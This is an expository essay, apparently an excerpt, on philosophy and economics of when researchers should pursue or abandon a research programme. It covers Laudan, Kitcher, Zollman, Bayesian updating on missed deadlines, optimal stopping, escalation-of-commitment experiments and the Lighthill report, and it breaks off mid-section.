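Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. Suppose an old tradition has solved 300 problems in a century but only two a year lately, while a new one has solved twelve in three years. A scientist who followed Laudan would accept the old tradition but work on the new one.

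Together, the two rules explain how scientists can change theories without acting irrationally. A new theory almost always starts with less evidence behind it than the established one. If scientists worked only on theories they already believed, nobody would collect the evidence that might change their minds. Laudan's distinction also weakens Feyerabend's dilemma, because scientists can stop believing in a programme and still work on it.

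### Who counts the problems?

Laudan's rule for pursuit depends on counting problems, which scientists can do in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the motion of the planets is one problem or nine. A group that wants a high rate can choose small problems or report one result as several. Weighting problems by importance would help, but members of rival traditions disagree about importance, and Laudan offered no common scale.

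The rule also favours young programmes. People in a new field begin with the problems that look easiest, so they solve many in the first few years whether or not their central idea is right. Prout's hypothesis, for example, had its first successes long before anyone could explain chlorine. A fairer test would compare the new programme with the old one at the same age, or compare how both do on the same problems.

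A programme that has just begun has no rate of progress. In 1980 the bacterial theory of ulcers had solved hardly any problems, so Laudan's rule gave Barry Marshall and Robin Warren no reason to start working on it.

Laudan's rule also doesn't clearly require anyone to stop. As stated in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990), the rule is that if a tradition is progressing faster than all its rivals, it is rational to pursue it. This leaves open whether it is also rational to pursue a slower one. If it is not, everyone should join the fastest programme. In 2000, every student of machine learning would then have worked on support vector machines, leaving nobody to work on neural networks.

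### The price of a test

A century before Laudan, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of research as a question of cost. Peirce measured gravity with pendulums for the US Coast Survey, and in 1879 he published a short theory of the economy of research. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Three extra measurements therefore halve the error of a single one, but after a hundred measurements, halving the error takes three hundred more. Peirce concluded that researchers should spend their next dollar where it buys the most knowledge, which is often not on the subject they have already studied most.

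He later applied the same reasoning to hypotheses, and thought that scientists should sometimes test an unlikely one first because it is quick to test. Suppose one explanation has a 60 percent chance of being right and takes 60 months to test, while another has a 5 percent chance and takes one month. A scientist who starts with the likelier explanation, and tests the other only if it fails, will work for 60.4 months on average. Starting with the unlikely one reduces the average to 58 months.

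Philosophers now discuss such questions as questions of pursuit-worthiness. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, develop Peirce's comparison of costs and benefits. For experiments, Fischer considers how much scientists stand to learn, how likely they are to succeed and whether the work is feasible. Fleisher adds that an easily tested theory can be worth working on even if it is false, because a failed test still teaches scientists something. He also counts a good analogy, such as that between gas atoms and billiard balls, as a reason to work on a theory, because it suggests further predictions to check.

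Supporters of almost any programme can claim this kind of promise, so critics need a way to challenge them. DiMarco and Khalifa (2021), in *Sins of Inquiry*, treat pursuit as a way of allocating resources and judge it by how well it stands up to criticism. Comparing two programmes is harder, because they may have different strengths that can't be measured on a common scale. Šešelja (2025) discusses the dispute over continental drift, the theory that the continents move. One programme may explore new questions while its rival refines established methods, and a programme with little work to offer now may still promise to fit well with other sciences.

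Philip Kitcher doubted that a theory's promise could justify an individual's choice to work on it. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) argues that someone who wants true beliefs should work on the better-supported theory, because developing a theory that is likely to be false is likely to produce more falsehood. Marshall and Warren have a good answer to this, since they could have learned from a negative result, but a scientist who spends twenty years extending an improbable theory without testing it does not. Still, Kitcher thought even this scientist's choice might make sense for a member of a community.

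### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher began with chemistry in the 1780s, when Antoine Lavoisier was challenging the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. He asked readers to imagine that the evidence makes the phlogiston theory 51 percent probable until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reduces it to 49 percent. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's that afternoon. Anyone directing chemistry as a whole would want some of them to switch later.

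The same thing can happen with methods. In another of Kitcher's stories, chemists can look for the structure of a molecule with X-rays or by building models. Each sees that X-rays are more likely to succeed, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a community can gain by dividing its work. Ten researchers can choose between two independent approaches to a problem. With n people working on it, the better approach succeeds with probability

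0.8(1 − e^(−n/2))

and the weaker one with probability

0.3(1 − e^(−n/2))

where e is about 2.718. The 0.8 and 0.3 are the chances each approach would have with unlimited staff. The bracket gives the share of that chance that n people can realise, which is 39 percent for one person, 63 percent for two and 92 percent for five. If the two approaches then succeed with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂).

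| People on the better approach | People on the weaker approach | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.795 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.816 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.826 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.828 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.807 |

The best split puts seven people on the better approach and three on the weaker one. A tenth person on the better approach adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of success, because it already has nearly all the staff it can use, while the same person working alone on the weaker approach adds about two and a half points. The community is therefore right to have three people on the weaker approach, even though they have only a 23 percent chance of success.

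This result depends on the size of the community. With five researchers or fewer, everyone should work on the better approach, because adding another person to it still makes a large difference.

The case for splitting researchers between two approaches also depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose each is as promising on its own as before, but both rest on one assumption that has an 80 percent chance of being true, and both fail if it is false. Putting all ten people on the better approach still gives a 0.795 chance of success, but splitting them seven and three now gives only 0.783. The weaker approach no longer protects the community against the main risk, that the shared assumption is wrong. Most real cases lie between complete independence and perfect correlation, and Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* calls it unsatisfactory to assume either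 extreme.

Some approaches also need a minimum number of people before they achieve anything, as when a large instrument needs a staff to run it. If one person moves to such an approach alone, their effort is wasted. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole group at once.

Incompatible theories are harder to divide people between than methods are. In Kitcher's calculation, the theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, with q₁ the larger. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount u₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its anomalies, which has probability p. Dividing is better when

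p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the two theories have probabilities of 51 and 49 percent, the right-hand side is 0.02u₁, and dividing the community is nearly always better. With 90 and 10 percent it is 0.8u₁, and the community would usually do better to put everyone on the more probable theory. Kitcher meant the formula for closely matched theories. It undervalues work on an unlikely theory because he assumes that a united community is certain to succeed if its theory is true, while a divided one succeeds only with probability p.

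Kitcher also has historical examples in mind. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift, and in the 1960s geologists came to accept that the continents move. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston long after most chemists had abandoned it, and the theory never recovered. Kitcher thinks this persistence served the scientific community well in both cases. Chemists could be more confident in dropping phlogiston because an able defender had tried hard to save it.

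### What a prize does to the split

A community of selfish scientists may divide its work better than one in which everybody follows the evidence. Kitcher supposes that the scientists all want a prize, and that everyone using a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. In the ten-researcher example, if all ten work on the better approach, each has about an 8 percent chance of the prize. Somebody will move to the weaker approach, because one person working on it alone has a 12 percent chance. A second person also gains by moving (9.5 percent instead of 8.8), but a third would lose. The group settles with eight people on the better approach and two on the weaker one, which gives it an 82.6 percent chance of success, almost the best possible.

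This calculation assumes that each successful approach earns its own prize, but scientists usually give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way to spread effort across research programmes that benefits society. He argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. People on the weaker approach risk losing the credit, so fewer of them choose it, and society wastes less effort repeating discoveries.

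In the ten-researcher example, the rule keeps too many people on the better approach. Suppose there is a single prize, and chance decides who was first if both approaches succeed. A researcher who is the only one to switch to the weaker approach has a 7 percent chance of the prize, compared with 8 percent for staying. Nobody switches, so the community's chance of success falls back to 0.795. The rule could do better with other numbers, but competition for credit does not guarantee a good split. A funder who wants people on the weaker approach may have to pay them to work on it.

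Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* that Kitcher and Strevens rely on findings being replicable. If the second person to reach a result gets almost no credit, few scientists will check the first person's work. The community may then abandon its other approaches because of a false result.

### Can scientists share too much?

Kevin Zollman studied how communication affects the variety of a community's work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with an example about doctors. An old drug works half the time. A new drug works slightly more often, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief in the new drug. In every round, the doctors give a batch of patients whichever drug they think is better, then update their beliefs by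 Bayes's rule from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.

Doctors who prescribe the old drug learn nothing new, because they already know how well it works. If they all go back to it, they never discover that the new one is better. In Zollman's simulations the new drug worked 50.1 percent of the time. At that rate, about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 patients have fewer than 500 cures. A doctor who is 52 percent confident in the new drug and sees a batch with 485 cures becomes 49 percent confident and gives it up. If all the doctors share their results, this one unlucky batch can lead every doctor who only slightly favoured the new drug to abandon it. If they are arranged in a ring and share results only with their two neighbours, most of them never see it.

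*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) found that groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to agree on the better option. The misleading 1954 study of stomach bacteria shows how a widely known result could turn a well-connected community away from the better option. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) found that researchers with extreme beliefs can also maintain a variety of approaches, because it takes more evidence to change their minds. But when extreme beliefs were combined with limited communication, the researchers disagreed indefinitely. Zollman concluded that a community needs this variety to last only for a time.

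The benefit of having fewer connections depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Rosenstock and colleagues tried many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring and the fully connected group differed by less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51 percent of the time. The difference disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups and larger batches also shrank it. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate, the ring found the better option every time and the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group took 20.

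Limiting communication therefore helps only when a few researchers are comparing nearly equal options with little data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many real communities are in that position, and they think researchers with little data have better remedies than ignoring some of it. The researchers can demand more evidence before settling a question, or some of them can keep trying the option that looks worse. In related simulations, limited communication helped researchers who tried the apparently worse option 5 percent of the time, but full communication was better when they tried it 35 percent of the time. It therefore seems wiser to pay a few people to continue with an unpopular programme, and let everyone see their results, than to rely on bad results spreading slowly.

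### Fewer people or nobody

Suppose five of the ten researchers are on the weaker approach. A critic who says that this is too many is right, since moving two of them raises the chance of success from 0.807 to 0.828. But if the critic persuades all five to leave, the chance falls to 0.795, which is lower than if nobody had moved. Evidence that a field should invest less in a programme may therefore not support the conclusion that nobody should work on it.

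To rule out any work on the weaker approach, the critic would need to show that its chance of success with unlimited staff is about 4 percent rather than 30 percent, that it depends on the same doubtful assumption as the better approach, or that it needs more people than the field can spare. A poor record or a better rival may not be enough to rule it out. How far missed deadlines can lower the 30 percent estimate is a separate calculation.

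An individual's choice depends partly on what everyone else is working on. A third person joining the weaker approach slightly raises the community's chance of success, but a fourth lowers it. Two students with the same opinion of the approach could therefore be right to make different choices, if one arrives after three people have already joined. Fleisher counts such facts about other people's work among the good reasons for pursuing a theory, a more generous view than Kitcher's original doubt about individuals.

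The example also assumes that the ten people have no other problems to work on. Kitcher notes that communities have to divide people between fields as well as within them. If the weaker approach had at most a 5 percent chance of success, a single researcher working on it would raise the community's chance by 0.06 percentage points, and could probably do more good by working on a different problem.

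## How much should each missed deadline lower confidence?

Suppose 100 research programmes look equally promising, but only 60 will eventually produce the promised result if people keep working on them. After five years, 30 of those 60 have succeeded. That leaves 70 programmes without a result, of which 30 can still succeed, so confidence in any one of them should fall from 60 percent to about 43 percent.

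The general rule compares the same two groups. Let p be the initial confidence that a programme is sound, and let S(t) be the chance that a sound programme would still have no result after t years. A share pS(t) of all programmes is then sound but still waiting. A share 1 − p is unsound, and all of these are still waiting too. Confidence after t years without a result is therefore

pS(t) / (pS(t) + 1 − p)

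How much a missed deadline should lower confidence depends on S(t), the probability that a sound programme would still not have succeeded by time t. Confidence falls sharply if S(t) is close to 0 and barely moves if it is close to 1. When astronomers failed to detect stellar parallax with early instruments, S(t) was close to 1, because even a sound programme was very unlikely to have succeeded by then.

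### The hope function

Most people find this calculation difficult, even in simple cases. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk. If it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. The students had to say how the chances change as they open one empty drawer after another.

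The chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 78 percent after one empty drawer, 67 percent after four and 33 percent after seven. But the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises from 10 percent at the start to 11, 17 and 33 percent after the same numbers of empty drawers. This is easier to see if the desk is imagined with two more drawers, both locked, which stand for everywhere else the letter could be. Each time the searcher rules out a drawer, fewer remain, so the locked pair makes up a larger share of them, and so does each drawer still to be searched.

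None of the 61 students gave a correct set of numbers, and only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises. Some refused to change their estimate at all. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues suspect that statistics lessons were partly to blame. Students learn that earlier coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some apply this to drawers, where earlier failures do matter.

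A researcher who says after many failures that success has never been closer may be right about the next attempt, even though the programme as a whole has become less likely to succeed. But this is true only if each failure rules out one of a fixed list of possibilities. If researchers lose track of which possibilities have failed and may try them again, each failure lowers both the next attempt's chance of success and the programme's.

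In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) apply the same reasoning to research. Their example is the search for how malaria spreads, in which researchers could test soil, water and many kinds of animal before Ronald Ross demonstrated in 1897 that mosquitoes carry it. In their model, at most one of the possible paths leads to success, and researchers try the cheapest paths first. S(t) is the share of untried paths. Each failure makes every remaining path more promising, so a rational researcher who starts searching never stops before succeeding, but searches more slowly as the paths become more expensive. Benkert and Letina warn outsiders that apparent stubbornness may be a sensible response to past failures.

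The warning applies to researchers who can list the possibilities and rule them out one by one. Even for them, if confidence starts at 60 percent, ruling out other paths can raise the chance that a particular untried path is the right one to at most two and a half times its original value, while the cost of trying a path rises without limit. The search goes on forever only because effort can shrink towards nothing, so a laboratory that needs a minimum staff would have to close at some point.

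### Two programmes that start at 60 percent

Most research programmes have no list of drawers, so their members have to guess at S(t) in some other way. The simplest guess is that a sound programme has the same chance of success every year. If the average wait is five years, the yearly success rate is 0.2 and S(t) = e^(−t/5). After five years S(t) is 0.37, and confidence is

0.6 × 0.37 / (0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4) = 0.36

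A constant rate of 0.2 assumes that people know how hard the problem is. If they think the rate is 0.2 on average but could be much lower, they should expect long delays more often. A convenient formula for the share of sound programmes still waiting after t years is then S(t) = 5/(5 + t). Half succeed within five years, but a third are still waiting after ten and a fifth after twenty. The longer a programme has waited, the more likely its problem is hard, so the yearly success rate of the remaining sound programmes falls over time, as 1/(5 + t).

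| Years without a result | Confidence with a constant rate | Confidence with long delays common | Yearly success rate with long delays common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The difference between the two assumptions is small at first but very large after twenty years. In the example of ten researchers choosing between two approaches, the weaker approach started with a 30 percent chance of success, and at least one researcher should work on it until that chance falls to about 4 percent. That takes about 12 years of failure if the rate is constant and about 46 if long delays are common.

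Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar calculation about artificial intelligence in 2012, quoted in the online copy of Falk and colleagues' chapter. They counted 56 years without success since the Dartmouth conference, where the field began. A wait that long would have had only a 0.3 percent chance of happening if the chance of success were 10 percent a year, but would have been unsurprising if it were 1 percent. The 56 years were strong evidence against a high yearly rate but gave little evidence for choosing between low rates. Muehlhauser and Salamon also noted that starting the count from a different event changes the answer.

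It is often better to count work done than years elapsed. Economists study the choice between continuing and giving up with "bandit" models, named after slot machines. A player chooses between a machine with a known payout and another that either pays well at random times or never pays. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses several players who can see one another's results. Until one of them succeeds, their confidence falls as it does with a constant rate in the table, except that t is their total work. Five teams working for one year without success lower confidence as much as one team working for five. By this measure, the sixty-year delay over the Moon's apsides counts as little more than five years.

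### When to stop

Confidence alone does not determine whether to continue. Another year of work is worth its cost if

confidence × yearly success rate × value of success > yearly cost

Suppose success is worth 50 times the programme's yearly cost. At the start, confidence is 0.6 and the yearly success rate is 0.2, so the expected return on a year's work is 0.6 × 0.2 × 50, or six times its cost.

With a constant rate, only confidence changes. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) shows that it is best to stop when confidence falls to the cost divided by the product of the rate and the value. Here that threshold is 1/(0.2 × 50), or 0.10, which the programme reaches after about 13 years.

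If long delays are common, confidence falls more slowly, but the yearly success rate also falls. After about 11 years, confidence is still 0.32, but the rate has fallen to 0.063, and 0.32 × 0.063 × 50 is about 1. The researchers should therefore stop two years earlier than with a constant rate, although they are three times as confident.

It can be right to stop a programme that may well be sound. If 100 such programmes follow this rule, about 41 will succeed before the eleventh year and the other 59 will close, including 19 that would have succeeded eventually. Keller and colleagues likewise find that the best policy sometimes gives up on a good option. A critic who wants a programme to end therefore does not have to prove that its central assumptions are false, and the possibility that they are true is not a sufficient reason to continue.

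The claim that success takes longer than people think is a weaker defence of a programme than it sounds. If long waits are normal, confidence in eventual success can stay high after missed deadlines, but next year's work is also unlikely to succeed.

This rule assumes that success is worth a fixed amount and ends the work. In Keller and colleagues' model, the first success leads to a series of others, which makes testing more valuable. Suppose an established method earns 1 unit a year, a new one would earn 2 if it is sound, and future earnings lose 5 percent of their value each year. With a yearly success rate of 0.2, a single group should continue with the new method until its confidence falls to 17 percent. Ten groups that share results and care about their total earnings should continue until it falls to about 2 percent, because one group's success would benefit them all. But if each group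 cares only about its own earnings and they all follow the same strategy, they stop at 17 percent however many there are, because each would rather let the others do the testing.

The yearly cost should also include what the same people could have achieved elsewhere. In *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) consider a firm whose only alternative is to look for another project. They report in their INSEAD Knowledge article, *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, that the best time to leave hardly depends on the chance of success when that chance is below about 50 percent. It depends mainly on how quickly projects usually succeed and how quickly the firm can find new ones.

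If every available project is equally unlikely to succeed, halving that chance halves the value of both staying and moving, so it doesn't change when a researcher should leave. The time needed to find a new project still matters. Suppose every project has the same small chance of being sound, and sound ones succeed at a yearly rate of 0.2. A researcher who needs a year to find a new project should leave each one after a little less than three years, while one who needs five years should stay for nearly six.

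According to Benkert and Letina, McCardle and colleagues suggest setting an "alarm clock" to end a search on time. Benkert and Letina think this may be short-sighted because it ignores what researchers learn from failure. Both can be right, because an alarm clock suits a project whose failures reveal little about what to try next but could easily stop a malaria researcher who has a short list of animals left to test.

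### What milestones add

Intermediate results can also raise or lower confidence while people wait for the final one. How much they change it depends on how much more often sound programmes reach them than unsound ones do.

After five years without success at a constant rate, confidence is 0.36. Suppose that among programmes still waiting at that point, 80 percent of the sound ones have reached a certain milestone, but only 30 percent of the unsound ones have. If the programme has reached it, confidence rises to

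0.36 × 0.8 / (0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.3) = 0.60

and the five years have cost it nothing. If the programme has missed the milestone, confidence falls to 0.14. But if 90 percent of sound programmes and 80 percent of unsound ones reach the milestone, reaching it raises confidence only to about 0.38. Publications and new staff are usually milestones of this weaker kind.

A real achievement can be weak evidence for the idea behind it. Chemists made antibodies that clear amyloid plaques, but they could have done so whether or not amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease, so the antibodies added little support for the hypothesis that it does.

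Milestones also affect how soon to expect the final result. If sound programmes must pass through three successive stages, with the same average total wait of five years, almost none will finish in the first year. Confidence then falls only from 0.60 to 0.59 after a year without the result, compared with 0.55 at a constant rate. But after ten years it falls to 0.09 instead of 0.17, because the total of three shorter waits varies less than a single wait with the same average. Members who ask for patience because the work has many stages should accept that a very long delay counts more heavily against them, unless they can show which stages they have completed.

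### Forecasts that change after each miss

Suppose a programme's members promise a result within five years, miss the date and promise it within another five. If they restart the calculation each time, S(t) returns to 1 and confidence to 60 percent. They could miss every deadline for a century and still be as confident as when they started. Without the restarts, three missed five-year forecasts should reduce their confidence to 7 percent, assuming a constant rate.

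People may honestly change a forecast because they have learned that the problem is harder than they thought. But the failure that taught them this should also make them less confident that the programme is sound. Suppose that of 100 programmes, 40 are unsound, 30 are sound and quick, and 30 are sound and slow. Within five years, 90 percent of the quick ones and 10 percent of the slow ones succeed, which leaves 3 quick, 27 slow and 40 unsound programmes without a result. Members of these programmes are right to make a longer forecast, since nine-tenths of the remaining sound programmes are slow. But their confidence that their programme is sound should have fallen from 60 to 43 percent, and their estimate of its chance of success in the next five years from 30 to about 8 percent.

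Supporters sometimes say that the years so far should not count because success was impossible until now. That would mean the yearly success rate has been zero, so S(t) has stayed at 1. They then need to explain what has changed, because otherwise the rate will still be zero next year and under the stopping rule they should leave. Neural network researchers, for example, could point to faster computers and larger collections of labelled data.

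A delay that people expected should change their confidence less than one that surprised them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point about people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model appears. Their reaction makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but if they saw it coming, they should have been more worried already. Similarly, a funder who is sure that a programme will miss its next deadline should lower their confidence now.

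### Who chooses S(t)?

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of S(t), and nobody knows S(t) for most research programmes. People can estimate something like it where there are many similar projects. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) uses records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body that develops internet protocols, to estimate how quickly authors learn whether their proposal will become a standard. No comparable records exist for programmes like string theory.

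Members and critics can therefore follow the same rule and reach very different conclusions. Suppose a member starts with 90 percent confidence and thinks long delays are common, while a critic starts with 30 percent and assumes a constant rate of success. After ten years without a result, the member should be 75 percent confident and the critic 5 percent. Their disagreement would be easier to settle if they had written down at the start how likely a sound programme was to succeed by certain dates. A public target, such as Anthropic's for interpretability in 2027, commits a programme's members to one such date, but they also need to say how likely they think they are to meet it.

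The value of success is just as open to dispute. Doubling it from 50 to 100 years' cost postpones the best time to stop from 13 years to about 17 at a constant rate, and from 11 years to about 19 when long delays are common. Someone who thinks success would be enormously valuable can therefore justify continuing for a very long time, so it makes sense to examine that figure as carefully as the confidence.

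By-products lower a programme's net cost. If its useful tools and measurements repay half of its yearly spending, the time to stop is the same as if success were worth twice as much. If they repay all of it, there is no reason to stop even if the promised result never comes. But supporters should count only by-products that the same people would not have produced as cheaply in other work.

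## Why do researchers and funders stay too long or leave too soon?

The people who estimate a programme's chances usually have a stake in the answer. A researcher may have spent ten years on the method, and a funder may have recommended it to a board. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such a stake affects judgement, mostly in experiments about business.

### Putting more money into one's own failures

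In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two struggling divisions would receive $10 million, while the rest learned that another officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered while the other declined further, or the reverse had happened. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

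In Staw's experiment, students decided how much money to give a failing company division. No amount was correct, since a failing division may need money more than a healthy one, so bias could only be detected by comparing students who saw the same results. Those who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it $3.6 million more than those who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people keep funding a bad decision because stopping would mean admitting that it was bad. Psychologists call this behaviour escalation of commitment.

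*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 400 people online and found a different pattern.

| Average given to the division chosen first | Original, 1976 | Replication, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, which failed | $13.1 million | $8.4 million |
| Another officer's choice, which failed | $9.4 million | $7.0 million |
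| Own choice, which succeeded | $9.2 million | $11.5 million |
| Another officer's choice, which succeeded | $8.4 million | $9.0 million |

People in the replication still favoured their own choices, but they did so whether the choice had failed or succeeded. They also moved money away from failures. Self-justification does not explain this well, because someone whose choice has succeeded has nothing to justify. The participants may have favoured their own choices because they thought those choices were good.

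Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers found even less in a Polish version (Economics and Business Review, 2021). Their 365 participants gave more to successful divisions, regardless of who had made the first choice. But the study left out a step in which Staw's students justified that choice in writing. Grant applicants have to write such justifications, so the omission may matter a good deal for research funding. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another attempt from 2022, with mixed results.

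Before these replications, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than 160 studies in a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, and found strong evidence that people are more likely to continue once they have spent money or time. Such a summary exaggerates an effect if psychologists seldom publish the experiments that fail to find it. Białek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which past spending swayed people in imaginary scenarios, but the same people did the opposite in a behavioural task. Past spending probably does make many people reluctant to stop, but it is much less certain that people put extra money into a project because they are to blame for its failure.

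Evidence from workplaces is thinner but more relevant to funders. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending and found less escalation when the lender monitored its decision makers more closely or replaced them. However, some decision makers resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating, apparently to avoid this intervention, and then committed further to the same borrower. If a research funder closes every programme that gets a poor rating, it should expect its staff to inflate ratings. Another remedy is to let someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it.

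None of these studies observed scientists deciding whether to drop a line of research, and persistence is often more reasonable for a scientist than for Staw's students. As Benkert and Letina pointed out, a researcher can learn from failures what to try next. After ten years of work on a method, a researcher is also better at it than at most others, and would lose that advantage by switching. Researchers can partly correct for the influence of their past work by asking whether someone with the same skills, but no history in the programme, would join it today.

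Scientists may also stay to protect their reputations. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people place more trust in decision makers who keep investing in a failing course of action. A scientist who feels no need to justify past work to themselves could therefore still lose other people's trust by leaving.

### After a star scientist dies

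A leading scientist who stays with a programme may also discourage other people from trying alternatives. Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that earlier researchers found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. The paper tests a version of Planck's claim in small biomedical fields where no revolution was under way.

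Azoulay and his co-authors started with a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists and selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They then used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find the papers closest in subject to each scientist's recent work. This gave 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each at the time of death. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the elite scientist was still alive.

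After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 percent, though that estimate is uncertain. Non-collaborators produced about 38 percent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent of biomedical research, but no more of the least-cited ones. Most of the new authors had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They wrote about its central topics, but drew on newer research and on research from other fields.

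Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had directly kept better ideas out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of this work, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, and by less than 4 percent after the deaths of the others. The increase also seemed smaller where a star's collaborators sat on grant panels, though comparing different kinds of subfield cannot establish the cause.

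A less troubling possibility is that outsiders stayed away because the star was already doing the work well. If so, the death created a vacancy rather than removing a barrier. The newcomers' papers mostly added to the subfield without displacing earlier research. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The abstract of the published article omits this conclusion, which went beyond the evidence because nobody knows how much the newcomers' work elsewhere would have been worth.

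These results show that people who could contribute to a field may stay out of it while a leading figure is active. This weakens Dawid's no-alternatives argument in any field with a few dominant figures, because capable people may not have looked very hard for an alternative. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences where teams are very small, as in pure mathematics, or very large, as in particle physics.

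### How promises become obligations

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology affect the people who develop it. Harro van Lente's thesis *Promising Technology* (1993) describes the main process. Researchers promise a result to get money. Once a funder accepts the promise, it becomes a requirement, because budgets, jobs and deadlines depend on it. Other groups then join for fear of missing something, which makes the promise look more credible although nobody has produced new evidence. By this stage, a researcher who admits doubts may put colleagues' jobs at risk.

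Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this research in 2006. They stress that expectations help to shape the future they describe. This can be useful. Chip companies, for example, planned their work around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and so helped to make it true. The review also discusses the observation that researchers often see more uncertainty in their own work than managers or investors do. If so, those who make funding decisions may be more confident in a programme than the researchers who know it best.

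Promises can be too optimistic even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams each have a 30 percent chance of success, and each estimates its own chance with a typical error of ten percentage points. On average, the most optimistic team will estimate its chance at about 45 percent. So a funder who picks the most promising proposal will usually pick an overestimate.

Most of the evidence comes from case studies of single technologies. They explain how promises could keep a weak programme going but do not measure how often this happens. Successful technologies also attracted large promises.

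### The Lighthill report

Funders who feel that researchers have let them down may also leave too soon. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic science, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in the field. The Council published his report in 1973.

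Lighthill divided AI into three parts: advanced automation, meaning practical tasks such as recognising printed characters; the use of computers to study the brain; and a "bridge" between the two, which consisted mainly of building robots that could see, plan and solve problems. He supported the first two, but thought the bridge had failed and that they would do better without it.

His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose among ten actions at every step, there are 100,000 possible plans with five steps and 10²⁰ with twenty. Programs that solved small puzzles by searching through the possibilities therefore failed on realistic problems. He thought the more successful programs relied on knowledge that people had supplied for one narrow task. Even with that knowledge, chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur.

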